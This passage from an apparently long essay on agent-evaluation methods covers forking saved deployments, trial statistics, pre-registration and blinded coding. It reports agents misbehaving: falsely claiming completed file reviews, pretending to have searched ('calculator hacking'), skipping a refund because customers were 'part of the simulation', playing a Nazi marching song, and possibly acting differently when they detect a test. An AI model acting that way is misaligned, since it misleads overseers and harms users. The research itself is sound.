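If nobody saved the state, a team can try to rebuild it by rerunning the recorded actions from the start. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how well this works in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, music and payment apps. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an old collection of GPT-4o attempts, without calling any model. A rebuilt run counted as a match only if its printed output, database changes and test results all agreed with the record, twice in a row.

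With the seed from the original settings, 42 of the 71 runs matched. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator to that seed before every action, 68 matched. Most of the extra failures under the first method came from trivial differences in printed text, such as the expiry of a login token (a code that proves an app user has logged in). When they compared only databases and test results, 66 runs matched under the first method and 70 under the second. But a live agent reads the printed text, and even a trivial difference could change what it does next.

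A rebuilt state can also pass every check and still be wrong. In one case, both methods had produced matching output, databases and test results. Liu and Lu then ran the same short program from each rebuilt state, which logged out and tried to reuse an early login token. One state rejected the token, while the other accepted it and created a new playlist. The first method had given the agent 20 different tokens during the run, whereas the second method and the original log had only one, and none of the checks had covered this difference.

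A shop that has run for a month would contain far more hidden details of this kind. Before relying on a restored state, a team should therefore perform the same ordinary operations, such as placing an order or issuing a refund, in both the original and the copy, and compare the results.

Records of real work are harder to rebuild than simulations. *Trace2Eval* (2026) reconstructs the files and software behind real users' sessions with coding agents. Human reviewers accepted 82.6 percent of the reconstructed workspaces. Replayed tool calls scored a mean of 0.92 for agreement with the original results, but the mean doesn't show whether the mismatches were in unimportant text or in facts the agent needed.

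Even a perfect copy of a saved state may be a poor place to start. *Returning to Development States* (2026) warns that the next agent may not understand how that state came about. A copy of a shop should therefore include the agent's notes and past messages as well as the shop's files. The copy also can't replace the original model if the developer has retired that model.

### A radio station and a marching song

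Andon Labs has combined a saved history from a real deployment with a simulated continuation. Its *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) describes four online stations. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran Backlink Broadcast, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 each ran one of the others. Each agent started with $20, enough to buy a few songs, and had to earn more.

A listener asked the Gemini station for "Erika", and the agent played it. "Erika" was the best-known marching song of the Wehrmacht, the army of Nazi Germany, and far-right groups still use it. After listeners complained, the agent apologised on air on the morning of 6 June. It said in German that the song had slipped through as supposed folk music, and thanked a listener called Leon for pointing out its history.

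Andon Labs wanted to find out how often such an agent would play the song, so it copied the agent's accumulated history and the station's environment and continued the run from there in simulation. It repeated the request 25 times with each of four models, and Petersson gives the results as shares of those trials.

| Model | Share of 25 trials in which it played the song |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Over 90 percent |
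| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 percent |

Petersson reports that in some trials, Gemini's reasoning mentioned the song's troubling historical associations and the need to be careful, but the agent still played it. A test that checked only whether the reasoning showed caution would have passed those trials.

More than 90 percent of 25 trials means at least 23. The differences between Grok, Gemini and the two models that always refused are too large to be explained by chance, but the individual rates are less certain. Gemini's true rate at this moment could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent, and the true rate for each model that always refused could be up to 11 percent.

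The trials also may not have included the model that made the original mistake. The station ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro in May, but the trials used Gemini 3.5 Flash. Andon Labs had upgraded the Claude station by late June and may have upgraded the Gemini station too. If it hadn't, the trials measured how a different Gemini model would have responded.

### What repeated trials at one fork can estimate

The 25 trials estimate how each model responds to this request after this particular history. Another station might have had different listeners, a different taste in music, or an earlier complaint about a song in the agent's notes. More trials from the same fork cannot show how much these differences affect the response.

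Suppose a model's true rate of playing the song varies from one history to another with variance τ², and that chance adds a variance of σ² to each trial. If a team makes k trials at each of f independent forks, its estimate of the average rate has a variance of

τ²/f + σ²/(fk).

Extra trials at the same forks shrink only the second term, just as extra runs on the same tasks do in a benchmark. Suppose the average rate is 50 percent and the rates at different forks have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Then τ² is 0.09. For a yes-or-no outcome with this average, the two variances add to 0.25, so σ² is 0.16.

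| Design | Total trials | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 trials at one fork | 25 | 31 |
| 1,000 trials at one fork | 1,000 | 30 |
| 5 trials at each of five forks | 25 | 16 |
| 1 trial at each of 25 forks | 25 | 10 |

Spreading the same 25 trials over five forks halves the error, while running 40 times as many trials at one fork hardly reduces it. One trial at each of 25 forks gives the most precise average, but it can't distinguish a model that complies half the time after every history from one that always complies after half of the histories and never after the rest. Running several trials per fork can distinguish them, and it also makes sense if a fork is expensive to set up. If copying a station cost ten times as much as one trial, the best number of trials per fork in this example would be about four.

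The forks have to come from separate histories. Forks from five moments at the same station share its listeners and the agent's notes, so they provide less information than forks from one moment at each of five stations.

Andon Labs chose this moment because Gemini had failed there. That makes the comparison somewhat unfair to Gemini, because the other models may have weak points in situations that nobody tested. A fairer comparison would fork every station at a moment when its own agent had made a mistake, or at random moments.

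Estimating how often something goes wrong in ordinary use requires sampling random moments, but most of them are uneventful. For a rare situation, a team can use the logs to estimate how often it arises, and runs forked from a saved state to estimate how often the agent then fails. If listeners make two requests a year for a song the agent shouldn't play, and the agent complies half the time, it will play one about once a year.

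### Histories written by another model

When Claude or Grok continued from the Gemini station's history, it inherited songs, messages and notes that another model had written. On its own station, Claude might have attracted different listeners or written itself a rule about political music. If Gemini's history was full of granted requests, Grok may have followed that example. Starting every model from the same history isolates how each responds to it, but doesn't show what history each would have created on its own.

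OpenAI has measured this problem in a simpler setting. To predict how often a new model will misbehave, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had the new model write a replacement (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). They compared predictions from about 1.3 million conversations with what the new models did after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred ten times in 100,000 might have been predicted to occur 15 times.

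The researchers then split the error for GPT-5.4 into two parts. They had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations, so that any error came only from differences between the simulation and the real service. They then measured the effect of inherited histories by comparing these results with GPT-5.4's continuations of GPT-5.2's conversations. The simulation caused the largest errors. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. This was 21 times as common in real use as predicted. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

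This is encouraging for forks, but weeks-long runs are a harder case. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from the same developer, the new model wrote only one answer, and users had written much of each conversation. An agent running a radio station writes most of the history. Inheriting a history from another developer's model could easily have a larger effect over a longer continuation.

Andon Labs could measure how much a model's history affects its behaviour, since it has four stations and four models. It could fork all four stations and run every model from each fork, which would show how each model behaves with its own history and with the other models' histories. At 25 trials for each of the 16 combinations, this would take 400 short trials. If Claude refused on its own station but complied on Gemini's, the history would explain much of the behaviour. Each station would still need several forks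 to separate the effect of a model's usual habits from the effect of one unusual week.

### Signs that the agent notices the simulation

An agent may change its behaviour if it realises that its customers are no longer real. In Vending-Bench, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a customer's refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model may also behave unusually well if it suspects that researchers are testing its ethics, which would make the refusals by Claude and GPT less reassuring.

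Petersson says forking greatly reduces this awareness, and that a model can't possibly detect the simulation in the first few turns. He demonstrated this on stage with a minutes-old copy of Andon Labs' San Francisco shop. When he asked one of the shop's agents whether it was in a simulation, it replied that it was running a "very real store". Petersson says models usually answer "absolutely" when they know they are in one. But one answer is weak evidence, since an agent could suspect a simulation without saying so.

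In a much larger test of whether models can recognise evaluations, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.38 percent of real conversations and 5.12 percent of the simulated continuations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of the examples in every group of conventional evaluations. Asking a model for a single answer at the end of a real conversation therefore seems to give it almost no sign that it is being tested.

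Longer continuations are more likely to give the model clues that it is in a simulation, such as a conflicting date. Andon Labs reports in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* that GPT-5's service gives the model today's date, which conflicts with the date in a simulation. In one example, GPT-5-mini noticed that its task was set in August 2026 while its system date was September 2025. A fork avoids this conflict if it runs on the same afternoon, but not if it runs months later or compresses a simulated month into an hour.

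The events can also seem implausible. Anthropic gave a model that designs tests access to real instructions, tools and code from deployments. In scenarios about cheating on tasks, its simulations were then taken for real deployments in 32.8 percent of comparisons, up from 4.6 percent. In very high-stakes or unlikely scenarios, however, the task itself became the main sign of a simulation, no matter how realistic the surroundings were. An agent might therefore recognize a test if a customer offered the shop a million dollars on the second day after the fork, whereas a tasteless song request is ordinary enough to seem real.

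Forks are therefore best suited to short decisions. A team that wants to see how a real shop changes over another month would have to simulate that month's customers, and by the end it would have lost most of the advantage of starting from a real history.

### Giving both models the same luck

When a team compares two models from the same fork or in the same simulator, it can give both the same chance events, such as the same late deliveries and the same number of customers each day. If the results of each model have variance s², and the results of the two models under the same events have correlation ρ, the difference between them has a variance of

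s² + s² − 2ρs² = 2s²(1 − ρ).

With separate events, the correlation is zero and the variance is 2s². A correlation of 0.6 reduces the variance to 0.8s², 40 percent as large. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation would then take about nine pairs of runs instead of 17 runs of each model.

The correlation can be this high only if chance events in the environment cause much of the variation. In *AutoVend*, a fixed strategy's results varied about a tenth as much between seeds as most agents' results did with the same seed. Variance is the square of that spread, so the seed would account for about 1 percent of the variance, and sharing the seed would save almost nothing. Sharing it would help more in a simulation with larger shocks, such as a supplier that disappears or a week without customers.

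The benefit may also fade as the two runs diverge. Many simulators draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If one agent places an extra order, the next number may be used to set its delivery time, while in the other agent's run the same number sets how many customers arrive. From then on, the two agents no longer face the same random events. This can also happen after a fork. In the simulators used by *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), such as Atari games, a restored copy continues the saved sequence of random numbers, but new actions can change what those numbers are used for.

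A simulator can reduce this problem by computing each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, for example the supplier and the date. When two agents try to move to the same place, *MicroVerse* similarly uses the seed and the agents' identities to decide who gets it. But the same event can still affect two agents differently. A late delivery harms only the agent that ordered from that supplier, and a price rise may ruin one agent's shop while increasing the value of the other's stock. If events often have opposite effects on the two agents, the correlation becomes negative and sharing events makes the comparison less precise.

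Shared events should therefore help most in short continuations from a fork, before the agents diverge. The team should still vary the events from trial to trial, because if all 25 trials restored the same random numbers, the result would apply only to that one set of events. It would be better to draw 25 seeds and use each once for every model.

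## What does writing down hypotheses in advance add?

A pre-registration is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses, measures and analysis, made before anyone sees the data. It limits how freely researchers can search the results for something striking. Weeks-long studies leave a lot of room for this, because researchers can count many behaviours in each run, each in many ways.

### How a long log yields a pattern

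Suppose a team compares two equally good models on 20 independent measures, such as discounts, lies and unanswered emails. Each measure has a 5 percent chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Real measures overlap, which lowers that figure, but a team can extract far more than 20 from a log. Ten behaviours, four time windows and three definitions of each behaviour make 120 possible comparisons.

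This can happen without cheating. A researcher who reads a log and notices more thefts in the last week will naturally decide to count thefts in that week, but would have counted something else if the data had been different.

Researchers can also influence the result by choosing which run to publish. Suppose two models, A and B, each commit fraud in 20 percent of runs. If a team runs each model once, there is a 16 percent chance that A commits fraud and B doesn't. If it runs each model five times and then picks one "representative" run of each, it can show that contrast 67 percent of the time. Akkil and colleagues may have chosen their representative towns fairly, but they registered no selection rule that would let readers check.

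The end date also affects the result. The two Claude agents in their mixed town committed no violations until day 10, so a nine-day study would have recorded no violations by either agent.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a result. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed no anchoring, some showed the reverse, and others showed more than people typically do. Part of this spread must come from real differences between models and from chance, but a researcher could still have picked a version to support almost any conclusion.

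Vaccaro mainly worries that running another version takes only seconds and pennies. Researchers can't afford to repeat a month-long run until they get the answer they want, but they can cheaply reread its log with a new definition of the behaviour. For long studies, that definition and the time window are therefore probably the most important things to register in advance.

### One behaviour, four rates

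False reports of completed work are a good example, because several teams have defined them differently. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and checked the tool calls to see which files the agents had opened. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs across twelve models, the agent left at least one file unread. Some agents then claimed a complete review, some admitted the gap, and others didn't mention it.

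| What counts as a false report | All 12 models | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit false claim, as a share of all runs | 36 percent | 36 percent | 8 percent |
| Explicit false claim, as a share of incomplete runs | 53 percent | 59 percent | 10 percent |
| False claim or silence about the gap, as a share of all runs | 55 percent | 36 percent | 62 percent |
| False claim or silence about the gap, as a share of incomplete runs | 80 percent | 59 percent | 76 percent |

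Grok seems much more honest than Opus if only explicit claims count, and less honest if silence counts as well. Both definitions of honesty are reasonable, so a team that chose between them after seeing the results could report either ranking.

Researchers also need a rule for judging vague claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), one agent wrote that a program "should start normally" although its test had never used the program's real services. *AgentSWE* (2026) counts a report as unsupported only if the records contradict it, so an honest report doesn't count as unsupported just because the program later fails a hidden test. *Push Your Agent* (2026) is stricter and counts a completion claim as false if fewer items than required have passed an outside check.

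### A worked registration

A team might have an agent run a simulated shop for 28 days. Each morning the agent receives ten tasks, such as refunding a customer or counting the stock, and each evening it reports on them. The team wants to know whether false reports become more common as the run goes on.

There is some reason to expect an agent to get worse over a long run. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, 267 of 331 claims that a task was complete were correct, and these claims became less reliable as the agent's record of actions grew longer. But harder tasks take more steps, so task difficulty may explain the decline. If so, an agent that gets ten similar tasks every day might not get worse.

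| What to fix | Entry in the registration |
|---|---|
| Conditions | One model in one scaffold, with the prompts, tools and simulator version attached |
| Model snapshot | A dated identifier, which the software compares with the name returned after every call |
| Number of runs | 16, each with its own seed |
| Primary behaviour | An evening report that says a task is done when the log shows the agent didn't do it |
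| Coding rule | Silence and phrases such as "should be fine" don't count; the rate is false reports divided by days |
| Time window | Days 1–7 compared with days 22–28 |
| Prediction | The rate is at least 15 percentage points higher in the last week |
| Outages | The simulated clock stops until the service returns, and the log records the gap |
| Human interventions | None after the run starts |
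| Exclusions | The team replaces a run only if an outside fault or a changed model ends it, and publishes its log anyway; a day without a report counts as a day without a false report |
| Stopping rule | No analysis before all 16 runs have finished |
| Analysis | Average change per run, with a 95 percent confidence interval |

If the change varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, 16 runs give about 80 percent power to detect a rise of 15 points. The confidence interval would extend about 11 points to each side of the average. The team can report a rise if the whole interval lies above zero, and the prediction has failed if the whole interval lies below 15 points. If the interval includes both zero and 15, the team has to report that the result is inconclusive. If the true rate doesn't change, the study has about an 80 percent chance of ruling out the predicted rise.

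Some registered predictions cannot fail. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of agents that edit their own instructions, registered a test based on how far an agent drifts after researchers restore its original instructions and clear its memory. Resetting the agent this way gives the model the same input that an unchanged agent would receive, so drift is zero or nearly zero by design. The test would have passed however the agents behaved, and the study now relies on a different comparison.

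The snapshot check comes from *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), whose software ends the run if the service returns an unexpected model name. Stopping loses little time in a short test but could waste 27 days of a month-long run, so the team should decide beforehand whether to accept that loss.

A registration should also describe any pilots because, as Vaccaro points out, a team may have tried 15 prompts and registered the one that gave the expected result. Where the team files the registration also matters, because sites such as the Open Science Framework keep a record that researchers can't quietly change. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) instead used timestamped files in the project's own repository.

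Even an outside registry can't prove that a team hasn't already run the study in secret. *PREP-Eval*, a general protocol for AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, suggests that outside feedback can discourage this, because reviewers may require changes to the plan. A team can easily run a simulation in secret, but can hardly do the same with a café that opens to the public on a known date.

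### SlowLab

In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) registered a study in which agents ran simulated greenhouses for a year. Each greenhouse had four compartments, and each crop took 180 days, so an agent had time for about two crops per compartment. It couldn't change a crop's climate settings after planting, but it could destroy the crop. The agent didn't know the plant variety or the exact properties of the building. At the end of the year, it recommended one set of climate settings, which the simulator scored by profit per square metre in three years of weather the agent had not seen.

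Three cheap models each ran the greenhouse twice at 48 new sites. Every campaign split into two branches after the first planting decisions. In one, the agent could read sensors while the crops grew, and in the other it saw only the totals for each finished crop. Ding and Feng treated the site as the unit of replication, chose the number of sites from an eight-site pilot and registered seven main tests, with a correction for multiple testing. They set €2 per square metre as the smallest difference that would matter.

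The baseline was a Bayesian optimiser, a program that fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next trial. The optimiser started from a standard grower's settings, which the agents didn't receive.

| Method | Score before any experiment (€ per m²) | Final score with sensors | Final score with totals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimiser | 29.34 | 33.62 | 34.34 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 | 30.38 |
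| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 | 29.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 | 28.31 |

With sensors, the agents finished €3.99 to €5.60 below the optimiser, and all three confidence intervals lay entirely beyond the €2 threshold. After a year of experiments, the agents were doing about as well as a grower could have done at the start. The sensors did not help any method. In at least 94 percent of each model's sensor branches, the agent planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, so the readings could not affect what it planted.

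Ding and Feng also gave the evidence from 64 campaigns to the other methods, and none made significantly better recommendations from it than the agents did. The agents' main weakness was therefore probably where they started and what they tried, rather than how they read the results.

The size of the gap depends on the simulator. When Ding and Feng increased the heat exchange through the side walls at 16 sites, DeepSeek's deficit fell to €2.19 and MiMo did slightly better than the optimiser. A campaign took only 60 to 85 model calls and cost less than 10 cents, so the simulated year involved far less agent work than a real month in a shop.

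Ding and Feng departed from their plan in several ways. The plan named a simpler optimiser, but it scored €7.30 below the standard settings in the pilot, so they replaced it before testing any of the 48 sites. They also ran the sites in order instead of at random, and a software fault led them to allow one branch more retries than planned.

The most serious departure followed a programming error. The software passed the climate settings in the wrong order to the optimiser and to a forecasting tool that the agents could use. Ding and Feng found this after the first part of the study. They reran all 192 optimiser campaigns and, from the point of the error, the 26 agent branches that had used the tool. The optimiser's score with sensors rose from €31.10 to €33.62. GLM's deficit grew from €1.43 to €3.99 and became statistically significant.

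The late correction strengthens the main result, which would normally look suspicious, but readers can compare both sets of results, and the reruns used the same sites, seeds and registered rule for tuning the optimiser. The correction also removed the original finding that all three agents were significantly worse at reading other methods' evidence. Ding and Feng acknowledge that a provider might have changed a model between the two parts.

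### Are registered agent studies common?

Pre-registrations seem to be rare among studies like SlowLab. Ding and Feng compared SlowLab with the seven closest benchmarks and simulators, including Vending-Bench, and marked none as fully registered and one as partly registered. This sample is weak evidence about agent research in general, because it was chosen for similarity to SlowLab and two of the seven had no language-model agents to evaluate. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute reported using pre-registration in 2024. Evaluators can also keep registrations private, so a public count would miss some.

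Several other agent studies from 2026 registered their plans, though mostly for many short runs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) planned 4,320 episodes in which agents served simulated users in two languages. An extra experiment was to include another company's agent, but that agent was dropped under a registered stopping rule because none of its 120 pilot episodes showed the failure under study. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports studies that Claude designed, ran and wrote up under a human author's direction. All but two of the studies that called a model were registered before the first call. Two later changes to the plans were not recorded before the work they governed.

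*IatroBench* (2026), which tests language models rather than agents, lists each registered analysis next to the one the researchers ran. They had planned to compare one set of automated scores with physicians' judgements and to revise the scoring prompt if agreement was low. They never made the comparison, and they produced these automated scores for only 245 of the 3,600 main responses. Without the registration, readers wouldn't have known that a planned check was missing.

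### Surprises, new models and small samples

Many researchers run weeks-long studies to find behaviour nobody expected, such as a shop agent promising to wear a blazer. Nobody could have registered a prediction of that behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers assess such studies in an open-ended way, for example by reading logs.

Vaccaro answers that researchers can still explore freely if they label the results as exploratory. This seems right, so a project like the AI Village has little need to register hypotheses until someone uses the project to claim that one model lies more than another. A team can also register one question and read the rest of the log without a plan.

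A harder problem is that models may change or disappear before a long study ends. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) use this turnover to keep researchers from tuning prompts to the model they test. A researcher registers the whole procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible, then runs the study on the first eligible model to appear, which didn't exist when the prompts were written.

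Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions where the true effect was zero. One was whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days. A false effect appeared in 44 combinations of model and prompt, and in 32 of these (73 percent) it vanished with the next model. But only about a quarter of all usable combinations showed a false effect, so about three-quarters of the false effects would have vanished with the next model even if the two models' results were unrelated. The protection therefore seems to come mainly from having a test that the researcher couldn't try beforehand.

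In the paper's registered test, six of seven false effects across both questions disappeared on Grok 4.20, which was released six days after registration. The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days, short enough for a month-long study. A team that needs to study one particular model can't use this method of waiting for a new model, and should register what it will do if its model is shut down partway through the study.

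Registration also doesn't add runs, but it can avoid the loss of power that comes from testing many measures. Suppose two models differ by two standard deviations. With one registered measure, five runs of each model give 79 percent power. If the team instead tests 20 measures and divides the 0.05 threshold by 20 to keep false positives rare, its power for each measure falls to about 24 percent. A permutation test couldn't reach the new threshold of 0.0025, because its smallest possible p-value with five runs of each model is 0.008.

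### Exploring some runs and testing others

A team can look for patterns in one part of its data and test them in another. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, used one part to make 13 specific predictions, wrote them down, and then scored the other part once. Nine held exactly as written. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which examines agents that give in to a majority, also used separate development data to choose its methods before the test runs.

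In long studies, the data for exploring and the data for testing should come from separate, whole runs. If a team explores data from a town's first two weeks and tests its hypotheses on the last two, a feud from the first day can produce the same pattern in both. Dividing the agents of one town into two groups has the same problem.

Splitting runs between exploration and testing weakens the test when there are only five. If two are used for exploration, three remain, and even with no real effect, all three would go in the predicted direction one time in eight, assuming both directions are equally likely. It is often better to explore all five and register a prediction for new runs. Five new runs would all go in the predicted direction by chance only one time in 32.

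Even one new run can be informative if the prediction is specific. Suppose one researcher thinks that 90 percent of towns run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 have no crime, and another thinks that only 30 percent do. A second crime-free town would be three times as likely under the first view as under the second, while a town with crime would be seven times as likely under the second view as under the first. Writing down these numbers before the run starts makes it harder for either researcher to explain away an unwelcome result.

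### Blinded coding

Even with a registered definition, some reports will be borderline, and a coder who expects more false reports in the last week may judge that week's borderline reports more harshly. Blinding the coder to the week and the model reduces this risk. In the shop example, the software could remove dates and model names, shuffle the reports from all 16 runs and attach only the log entries needed to check each claim. Smyth and colleagues similarly gave their automated judge the agent's final report and a list of the files the agent had opened, but not the full transcript.

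Blinding is rarely perfect, because models have recognisable styles and a report may mention something from an earlier week. The team can ask coders to guess the week and publish how often they guess correctly. Automated coders need the same treatment, since their error rates can differ between conditions.

The coding should also be final before anyone reveals the labels. *Gubernaut* (2026), which tests software for regulating agents' emotional tone, fixed its pass criteria before generating any text. It then used file hashes to confirm that no transcript had changed between judging and unblinding.

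### Several small studies with one protocol

Teams that can each afford only a few runs could register the same protocol and combine their results. Suppose six teams each run two models three times each. No single team can get a p-value below 0.10 from a permutation test. Together they have 18 runs of each model, more than the 17 needed to detect a difference of one standard deviation. A combined test that shuffles the model labels within each team has 20⁶, or 64 million, possible arrangements, so it can reach very small p-values.

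The teams' simulators, providers and operators will differ, and so may the true difference between the models. If that difference varies across teams with variance τ², and results vary between runs with variance s², then k teams with n runs of each model estimate the average difference with a variance of

τ²/k + 2s²/(kn).

If s is 1 and τ is 0.5, six teams with three runs of each model have a standard error of 0.39. One team with 18 runs of each would have a standard error of 0.60 when generalizing to other such set-ups, because all its runs share one simulator and one group of operators. But variation between teams reduces the six teams' power to detect a difference of one standard deviation to below 80 percent.

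A shared protocol must specify the coding rule, the time window and the handling of broken runs, or the teams will measure different things. Each team should also run both models in the same period. PREP-Eval could serve as a template because its planning stage ends with a registration and its final report is meant to explain every deviation from the plan.

All the teams have to register before any of them sees results, and publish whatever they find. Otherwise teams with dull or unwelcome results may drop out, and the combined study will exaggerate the difference.
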